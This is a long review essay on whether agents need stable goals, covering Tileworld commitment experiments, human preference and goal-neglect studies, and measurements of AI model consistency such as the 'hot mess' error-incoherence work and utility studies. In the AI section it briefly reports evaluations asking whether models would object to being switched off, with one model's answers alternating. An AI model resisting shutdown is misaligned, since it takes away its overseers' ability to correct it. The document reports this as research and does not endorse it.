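In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler Tileworld without tiles, where an agent scored by walking to a hole. The agent always knew where all the holes were and made correct, complete plans for reaching one hole at a time.

The experimenters compared three kinds of agent. A bold agent reconsidered its plan only when it had finished it, a cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and a normal agent reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. The experimenters varied how many steps the world took for each step of the agent, and how long the agent had to stand still to make a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. If holes worth 400 points appeared during a run and the agent scored 100, its effectiveness was 0.25.

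Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes four time steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 time steps. An agent that replans every five steps needs 8 + 10 = 18. The cautious agent, which replans at every step, needs 40 + 10 = 50, by which time the hole may have gone. If planning took no time, all three would arrive after ten.

The bold agent loses out when its plan becomes pointless. If the hole disappears after its third step, it walks the other seven for nothing. Suppose that at a given moment there is a probability *q* that the plan has become pointless, that noticing this would save *w* time steps, and that replanning costs *p*. Then it is worth stopping to check if

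q × w > p

Suppose noticing a change would save six time steps and replanning takes one. Checking then saves time on average if *q*, the chance that there is a change to notice, is more than one in six. If replanning takes four steps, *q* has to be more than two in three. Caution works better when the world changes faster, because *q* is higher, and boldness works better when planning is slower, because the replanning time *p* is higher.

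Kinny and Georgeff's results fit this reasoning. As Cariani summarises them, the bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because they didn't waste time reopening questions, and the cautious agents did best in a very fast one. Schut and Wooldridge later found the same reversal in their own version of the simplified world. When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one once the world was taking about 28 steps for each step of the agent. When a plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's performance fell more than any other agent's.

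Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent clearly beat the cautious one in slow worlds even when planning took no time, which is puzzling because checking should then do no harm. They say this agrees with the natural intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. But if nothing has changed, an agent that replans instantly should arrive at the same plan. So something else about the simulation must have penalised the cautious agent, and they don't identify it.

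Cariani also prefers the word "stubborn" to "bold", since boldness isn't the obvious quality of someone who never changes their plans. A more substantial criticism is that all three of Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a schedule, regardless of what had changed. A person heating a pan of milk, by contrast, watches it more closely once it starts to rise.

### Does commitment always help?

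A few years later, Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent had more to think about because it now had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles at certain places, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of matching shape. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

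More committed agents tended to do better, but beyond a certain level, extra commitment made no difference. Agents that were already very uncommitted did no worse when they became even less committed.

Pollack then compared the most committed agent with the least committed one at each rate of change. The table gives some of the results. The t-value is the difference between the two average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a difference with a t-value near zero could easily be due to chance.

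| Rate of change | t-value | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | Quite possibly |
| 5 | 3.15 | Very unlikely |
| 20 | 7.00 | Extremely unlikely |
| 40 | 3.16 | Very unlikely |
| 60 | 0.71 | Quite possibly |

In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task, and scores varied too much from trial to trial to show a clear difference between the agents. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything. At speeds in between, commitment clearly helped, although Pollack describes the benefit as "not enormous".

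The benefit rose and then fell as the world sped up, which Pollack attributes to two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to think about them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But an agent in a fast world completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity.

Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which the uncommitted agent did better. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Deliberation took more work in Pollack's world, which favours commitment. Even the most committed of Pollack's agents occasionally reconsidered, because its filter made exceptions for options that looked important enough, so it may have avoided the worst effects of holding to a plan too long. A rate of 20 in one version of Tileworld also needn't mean the same as a rate of 20 in another, so the rate at which cautious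 agents start to do better probably doesn't carry over between experiments.

### Agents that choose when to reconsider

In all these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust its commitment while it was running, since a designer often won't know how quickly the world will change. They borrowed an idea from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action, with its own drawbacks and benefits. The agent deliberates if it estimates that deliberating is worth more than taking the next step of its plan.

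Full estimates of this kind are expensive, so the Tileworld agent used a shortcut. It reconsidered when

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

Suppose the average distance is ten squares and the agent is six squares from its hole. If it estimates that one new hole has appeared, the right-hand side is 10 and it keeps walking. If it estimates two, the right-hand side is 5 and it stops to think. The closer the agent is to its hole, the more new holes it takes to make it stop.

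Schut and Wooldridge tested bold, cautious and adaptive agents on a 20 × 20 grid, at rates of change from 1 to 80 and with planning that took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the other two at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was only about as effective as the bold agent, but it made far fewer moves.

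As expected, the adaptive agent became less committed to its plans when its world changed faster. It also became less committed when planning took longer, the opposite of what the calculation above implies. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can happen while the agent is planning, so it makes sense to replan sooner. However, the rule they used in Tileworld doesn't account for planning time. Slow planning gives new holes more time to appear, and under the rule, new holes prompt the agent to reconsider. The result may therefore come from this particular rule, and may not show that agents that plan slowly should reconsider more often.

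Cariani doubts that the two sides of the rule are good estimates of anything the agent cares about. They leave out how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiment every hole was worth ten points, so ignoring the points did no harm, but the rule would need changing if holes varied more in value. Cariani proposes a more general principle, that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. Someone with tickets for a musical in New York might reconsider the trip on hearing that a favourite singer will be performing near home that night, before working out what it would cost to cancel the hotel.

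### How close do these agents come to the best possible?

Earlier Tileworld experiments only compared agents with one another, so even the winners might have been far from optimal. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons tried to find out how far. They treated the simplified Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. In principle, a computer can work out an optimal policy for such a process, meaning the best action in every state.

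The difficulty is the number of states. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, so there are

n² × 2^(n²)

states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million and a 5 × 5 grid about 839 million, which is roughly the limit for direct calculation. A 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. On the 20 × 20 grid that Schut and Wooldridge used, the number is about 10¹²³.

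Simari and Parsons therefore had to use approximate policies. One was based only on the three holes nearest to the agent. Another combined solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent, so the agent could see three squares in each direction. They compared these policies with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each model 20 times at each rate of change.

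On the 7 × 7 grid, the three-hole policy beat the BDI agent, even when the agent could replan without penalty. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the approximate policies in slow worlds and never did worse in fast ones. The second result shows that a simple method that can handle the whole problem may beat a sophisticated one that can't, because the BDI agent could see the whole board while the approximate policies relied on methods built for a much smaller one. It doesn't show that committing to a plan beats choosing optimally. Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary, and they expected better approximations to be possible.

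The agent that did best on the small grid has no intentions. At each step it looks up the best action for its current state, so it turns towards a better hole as soon as one appears. Even in a task that takes many steps, then, an agent can do very well without committing to a plan, as long as somebody has done enough calculation beforehand. It does need the fixed set of rewards that the computer used to work out the policy.

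### Changing the plan while keeping the goal

How firmly an agent should hold to its plans depends on how fast its world changes, how long it takes to think and how much it loses by missing an opportunity. Neither always sticking to a plan nor constantly reconsidering it is best in every environment. The bold agent wastes effort on holes that have already disappeared, while the cautious one is still deciding whether to walk to a hole when it disappears. The same considerations presumably apply to present-day AI agents that must decide when to rewrite their written task lists.

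These experiments provide only limited evidence about erratic agents, because none of the agents changed its mind at random, as a system might if it kept reinterpreting a vague instruction. Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it, and a cautious agent may reconsider at every step and choose the same hole each time. If it does badly, the reason may be the time it spends thinking rather than any change of direction. The commitments were also short, even for the most stubborn agent, since no hole on a 20 × 20 grid is more than 19 steps away when diagonal moves count as one step.

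More importantly, none of these agents ever changed its final goal, which was to score points. The control loop lets an agent update its beliefs, options, intentions and plan, but not the standard it uses to choose between options. Cariani mentions that people sometimes reconsider because their desires have changed, as when someone with theatre tickets stops enjoying musicals. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent allows for this, but their logic doesn't explain what would make its goals change. The results therefore bear on how stable an agent's plans should be, but not on how a change in its final goal would affect its competence.

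The experimenters couldn't answer that question with the effectiveness measure anyway, because it counts only points. If an agent lost interest in holes halfway through a run and began visiting the corners of the grid instead, its score would stop rising, however efficiently it reached them. To find out whether the change had made the agent less competent, the experimenters would have to judge each half of the run by what the agent wanted at the time. It would probably be as good at reaching corners as it had been at reaching holes, since both depend on the same ability to find a route across the grid.

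## Are people capable in spite of unstable goals?

The agents in the Tileworld experiments had the same goal throughout, which was to score points. People's goals are less constant, yet people run hospitals and finish doctoral theses. Loosemore counts people as billions of working examples of stable motivation, so it matters how stable their motivation is and in what respects.

### Choosing in circles

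The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences, like those in the money pump, in the laboratory. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked Harvard undergraduates to choose between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
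| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number, but they saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small differences in odds between neighbours and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between A and E and choose the better odds.

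Tversky held a preliminary session with 18 students and invited back the eight who tended to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, they faced every pair 20 times. Six of the eight made circular choices, at least going by the option each student chose more often in each pair. The first student chose A over B in 75 per cent of trials, B over C in 85 per cent, C over D in 80 per cent and D over E in 85 per cent, but chose A over E in only 15 per cent.

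The students were almost certain that their preferences were consistent. One very accurately described the rule he was using. When asked whether it might make his preferences circular, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky doubted that this behaviour was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, and here the average payoffs of the best and worst gambles differed by less than 40 cents. The shortcut causes trouble mainly when someone arranges the options to exploit it. Tversky imagines a car buyer who plans to buy the basic model for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems cheap next to the price of a car. When the total reaches $2,593, the buyer realises that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for the extras.

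### A different ranking on different days

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that choices like the ones these students made don't show that anyone has circular preferences. Their example is an academic who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Given two possible meeting places, she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught.

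| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Taken together, these choices go in a circle, although her ranking on any given day does not. The company board that voted in circles had the same problem, with three directors in place of three weekdays.

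Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore use a different test. If someone has a consistent ranking at every moment, even one that changes from moment to moment, the frequencies of their choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time must hold both preferences at once at least 80 per cent of the time, so they should choose A over C at least that often. If they choose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain their choices.

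Tversky's first student chose A over D in 45 per cent of trials and D over E in 85 per cent, so he should have chosen A over E in at least 30 per cent, or six out of 20. He did so in three. With so few trials, that gap could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke the rule by a statistically significant margin. They then ran the experiment again with 18 students they hadn't preselected, using updated prizes and two additional sets of gambles. Again, only one student significantly broke the rule.

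This is good evidence that truly circular preferences are rare, though researchers still debate it. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and fitted the data with a model that can produce either circular or transitive choices, depending on its settings.

Passing the test isn't evidence that preferences are stable, however. Even someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass. The model that fits the data lets each person's ranking change between trials, rather than treating departures from one fixed ranking as mistakes. The students' preferences changed between trials, though they may have been perfectly consistent each time they chose.

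These findings do little to undermine Loosemore's view of human motivation. If many weak constraints together determine a choice, a slight change in a few of them can change which of two nearly equal gambles a person picks. His claim is about broad motives such as empathy, and nobody in these experiments had to choose between helping and hurting people.

More reflective people may be somewhat more consistent, but this seems to depend on the kind of choice. *Measurements of Rationality* reports that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, made more transitive choices when the options were abstract. It found no clear relationship when the options were specific.

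### Preferences that reverse

People's preferences can also depend on how they are asked. A person might choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 10 per cent chance of $100, but demand a higher price for giving up the second bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that such reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots, and that circular preferences can't adequately explain them. People overprice long shots because the size of the prize influences them more when they name a price than when they choose.

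Preferences can also reverse just because time passes. One common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 0.2 for a student who has to choose between going to a party and working on an essay. The party is worth 60 to her on the night. The essay is worth 100, but only when she gets her mark five days later.

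| When she considers it | Value of the party | Value of the essay | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the party | 60 / 3 = 20 | 100 / 4 = 25 | the essay |
| 2½ days before | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 | neither |
| On the night | 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 | the party |

Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. If the value of any reward halved with every five days of delay, she would prefer the party both on the night (60 to 50) and ten days earlier (15 to 12.5). With hyperbolic discounting, she sincerely plans to write the essay and then goes out. If there is a party every week, she could keep planning to write it and never start.

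For a long project, this is a worse problem than changeable tastes in gambles, because the temptation keeps coming back and always pulls in the same direction. But she has wanted both a good mark and a good time throughout, so her final goals needn't have changed. Her change of mind is also predictable, so she can prepare for it.

### Clever patients who can't finish their errands

People sometimes fail to act on a goal they still have. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients with injuries to the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, but had severe trouble with two tests that required them to organise several simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes.

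In one test, the patients had to divide 15 minutes between six tasks, which meant stopping each one without being told to. In the other, they had to do a list of errands in a shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf, while following rules, such as spending as little as possible. The patients typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients couldn't bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. If so, the patients' motives survived the injury, as Loosemore might expect, but no longer reliably controlled what they did. Three patients are too few to show how common this is.

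### Knowing a rule and ignoring it

Healthy people can do something similar. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, define goal neglect as disregarding a requirement that one has understood and still remembers. They found that it was extremely common after frontal damage and that, in new tasks with several requirements and little feedback, it was closely linked to general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

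In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley describe an extreme case. A patient had string and scissors in front of him and had been told not to cut the string yet, but he started cutting. When someone pointed out the mistake, he kept cutting and said he knew he wasn't supposed to.

They also report early experiments with a test for goal neglect. Pairs of letters and numbers flashed on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and people had to read out the letters on one side only. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left.

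Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the signs throughout the first 12 trials, although all 15 could state the rule correctly before and afterwards. Five of seven patients with frontal damage failed in the same way. Healthy adults who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair, an intelligence test made up of unfamiliar visual puzzles, were almost certain to neglect the signs. Nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did so. Few people had such extreme scores, though, and the overall correlation was a modest 0.38. It was 0.54 in a second group of 41 people in their sixties.

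The number of instructions mattered too. In another experiment, people also had to press a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first set of trials, they missed about three dots on average if they heard about the dots first, and nearly seven if they heard about them after the long instructions for the letters. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier research in which such failures depended on the total complexity of the instructions rather than on how much people had to do at any one moment. The paper's own study found that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems was more closely linked to the ability to keep to new rules than to scores on several standard memory tests.

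### How can both findings be true?

Shallice and Burgess seem to separate intelligence from the ability to keep to a goal, while Duncan and his co-authors link the two. They differ partly because they used different kinds of intelligence test.

The WAIS, a widely used IQ test, averages a person's scores on many tasks. Some of these, such as defining words, depend on knowledge acquired long before the injury. The Culture Fair depends much more on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Duncan and Baddeley gave the Culture Fair to three frontal patients of the kind researchers had cited as proof that such injuries spare intelligence.

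| Patient | IQ on the WAIS | IQ on the Culture Fair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 87 |
| B | 130 | 109 |
| C | 128 | 99 |

On average, they scored 30 points lower on the unfamiliar puzzles. A person can therefore have a high IQ score despite a serious loss of the ability most closely linked to goal neglect.

This is only part of the explanation, because some patients have more trouble with errands than their fluid intelligence would predict. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) found that low fluid intelligence fully explained frontal patients' difficulties with a standard card-sorting test, but not their difficulties with the Hotel task, in which people have to divide their time between several clerical jobs.

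In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) confirmed this with 32 patients and 30 healthy people. Their version of the Hotel task allowed nine minutes for three sorting jobs, so the ideal was three minutes on each. The patients' times differed from the ideal by a total of 335 seconds on average, against 158 for the healthy group. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the Culture Fair.

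So goal neglect and trouble with errands are probably different problems that overlap. Someone who neglects the plus sign has failed to act on a new instruction. Someone who sorts invoices for nine minutes has followed the instructions for that job but failed to stop without being prompted. The first failure seems to depend heavily on fluid intelligence, while the second also depends on other things.

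Smith and colleagues doubt that those other things amount to a single ability. Patients who did badly on one of their lifelike tests didn't generally do badly on the others, and the worst performers had injuries in many parts of the brain. They suggest that everyday tasks combine so many mental processes that damage to any of them can cause trouble.

### What keeps people on course

If people's preferences waver and they forget their goals, they need help to finish anything long. Practice provides some of that help. In the experiments with the plus and minus signs, people who followed the rule once very rarely went back to ignoring it. A habit helps more, because someone who writes every morning after breakfast doesn't have to decide each day whether to write.

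Written plans are useful, but people also need reminders to follow them. The 15 healthy adults who ignored the signs did so even though a sheet of paper on the table to their right said PLUS and one to their left said MINUS. They did better when somebody drew their attention to the rule. Seven of them started following it soon after the experimenters asked them to repeat it. In the older group, everyone was following it by the end, after the experimenters began pointing out each mistake. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients did better on the Hotel task when an occasional sound interrupted them to remind them of their overall goal. The parcel by the front door works because its owner can't leave without passing it. A plan likewise needs something that reminds people to look at it, such as a weekly meeting.

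Deadlines and penalties help people whose preferences reverse. Ten days before the party, the student could give a friend a deposit that she will lose if she goes. If losing the deposit would feel like a loss of 15 on the night, the party will be worth 60 − 15 = 45, less than the essay's 50, so she will stay in and write. She has to arrange this while she still prefers the essay, and the friend has to refuse to return the money if she changes her mind.

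An early deadline can work without any penalty. Suppose her tutor wants to see a draft the day after the party, and the tutor's praise would give her half the satisfaction of the final mark. On the night, the essay is then worth

50 / (1 + 0.2 × 1) + 50 / (1 + 0.2 × 5) ≈ 42 + 25 = 67

which is more than the party.

Institutions provide many of these supports at once. An employer pays monthly wages for work that may not be useful for years, sets deadlines, keeps records, and replaces people who lose interest. Institutions can even keep a project going beyond a human lifetime. Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880, after a gap of nearly three centuries when little was built. The nineteenth-century builders could follow a medieval drawing of the west front.

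These supports still require people to have somewhat stable goals. Somebody has to want the essay or the cathedral long enough to set up the arrangement, and people later have to be willing to keep to it. If the student's preferences changed at random every minute, she would be as likely to ask for the deposit back as to hand it over.

### How far does the human example go?

People can be competent in some ways without stable goals. Tversky's students were capable enough to get into Harvard, and the patients who couldn't manage a list of errands could still do well on demanding tests.

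The evidence better supports the claim about long tasks. Shallice and Burgess's patients failed at tasks of just 15 to 30 minutes when they had to remember for themselves to move on. Healthy people manage projects that last for years, but usually with reminders, deadlines and other people to keep them going. So long tasks do seem to need a steady direction, but some of it can come from outside the person. This also weakens Loosemore's use of people as an example, because some of the stability he attributes to the design of human motivation may come from people's surroundings.

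These experiments can't show how well people would cope if their final goals kept changing. Tversky's students presumably wanted to win money in all five weeks, and the patients apparently still wanted to do their errands.

Humans give us even less evidence about open-ended self-improvement, since nobody has redesigned their own brain. Education is perhaps the closest thing to it. Someone might start studying medicine to please her parents and come to care about her patients for their own sake. By the time she qualifies, she is far more capable and no longer has the goal she started with.

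## Do AI models become more consistent as they become more capable?

An AI model's consistency is much easier to measure than a person's. Tversky took five weeks to put each choice to his students 20 times, while a model can answer the same question 20 times in a few minutes, in separate conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers. These tests measure whether a model's answers and preferences change between attempts, wordings or contexts, but not whether it can keep a goal through a long task.

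On most measures, larger models are more consistent. The best-known contrary evidence uses a measure of inconsistency that can rise even when a model changes its answers less often.

### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are. This idea is called the hot mess theory because people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet and yet constantly undermine their own plans.

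Sohl-Dickstein expected a powerful machine to become incoherent, which is almost the reverse of Loosemore's view that an incoherent machine would stay weak. Both doubted that an AI would pursue one bad goal with superhuman skill, but if Sohl-Dickstein is right, incoherence doesn't stop a system from becoming intelligent.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists about 60 entities, drawn from lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. None of them knew the theory. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities that the first group considered more intelligent were those that the second group considered less coherent.

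The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have interpreted "coherence" differently. Sohl-Dickstein also mentions that people may understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's, which would make the crow look less coherent even if it isn't. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought the survey was neat but too weak to support the conclusions.

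Even if the theory is true and cleverer agents are less coherent, they may still get more done. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of it applied coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently scores 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent scores 30.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

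Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

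error-incoherence = variance / error

The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Their coding experiment gives the simplest example. A model writes a program, which scores 1 if it passes a particular test and 0 if it fails. If 8 out of 10 attempts pass, the average score is 0.8. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which add up to an error of 0.2.

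| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The models in the first and last rows are equally consistent, since each gives its usual result 8 times out of 10, but the better model has four times the error-incoherence. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. A model can therefore have high error-incoherence while its total error is small and falling.

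### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. These were among the leading models in summer 2025 but are now well behind. The tests were two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA, on advanced science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being switched off. The models usually made at least 30 attempts at each question.

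The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model's reasoning was longer on average. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because wavering between two answers may itself make a model write more.

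In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. Someone who asked only once could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about the model's preferences.

Giving a model a larger budget for reasoning improved its accuracy, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence much more. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With the figures in the last row of the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting someone's email.

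The results for model size are less clear. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group and had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

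The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the larger networks learned which point to aim for more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably. However, each network always took its most likely next step, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

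### Does the measure rise because models improve?

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A nearly perfect model would count as extremely incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critic also thinks the paper's abstract reported the results on model size selectively. In most experiments, error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew, and for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five question groups.

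In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". Another reply defended the results on size because two of the three main settings showed a clear rise in incoherence. But those two settings are the 2023 survey and the experiment with small networks, so neither measures a working language model. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent in their revised online summary.

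Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly

answers that differ from the model's usual answer / answers that are wrong

If two models each give their usual answer 8 times out of 9, the one whose usual answer is right scores 1.000, the maximum, while the one whose usual answer is wrong scores 0.125.

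Suppose a small model and a large one each answer ten questions ten times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 5, with two slips on each | 5, with one slip on each |
| Questions it always gets right | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 10 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 10/60, or 17% | 5/5, or 100% |

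The large model makes a twelfth as many errors and changes its answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is about six times as high. Error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves, if the model stops making occasional errors and misses only a few questions that it always gets wrong. This may be why the trend differs between easy and hard questions.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often the model misses a question it usually gets right. Even on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the larger models were more consistent. They found the same on GPQA.

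Error-incoherence is still useful for predicting what a failure will look like. If it is high, a second attempt may well succeed, but if it is low, the model will probably repeat its mistake. The finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length also holds despite the criticism. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy by itself should usually reduce error-incoherence, yet it increased. Even the critic on LessWrong thought the researchers could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length.

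### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

A model can get its facts right every time and still have no settled preferences about what happens. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order, and combined the results.

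They then looked for a single scale that could explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ, and its utility on any particular occasion varies around that average with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, this is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more they look like one ranking with some noise added.

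The formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and larger models chose in circles less often. For the largest, the chance of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1 per cent. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

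The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of unrelated software text.

But the order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently took $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. This is plausible, and treating these answers as indifference made the formula fit better. But it also means that a habit of picking the first option counts as indifference in their measure, though others might call it inconsistency.

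### A ranking that disappears

In one analysis, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

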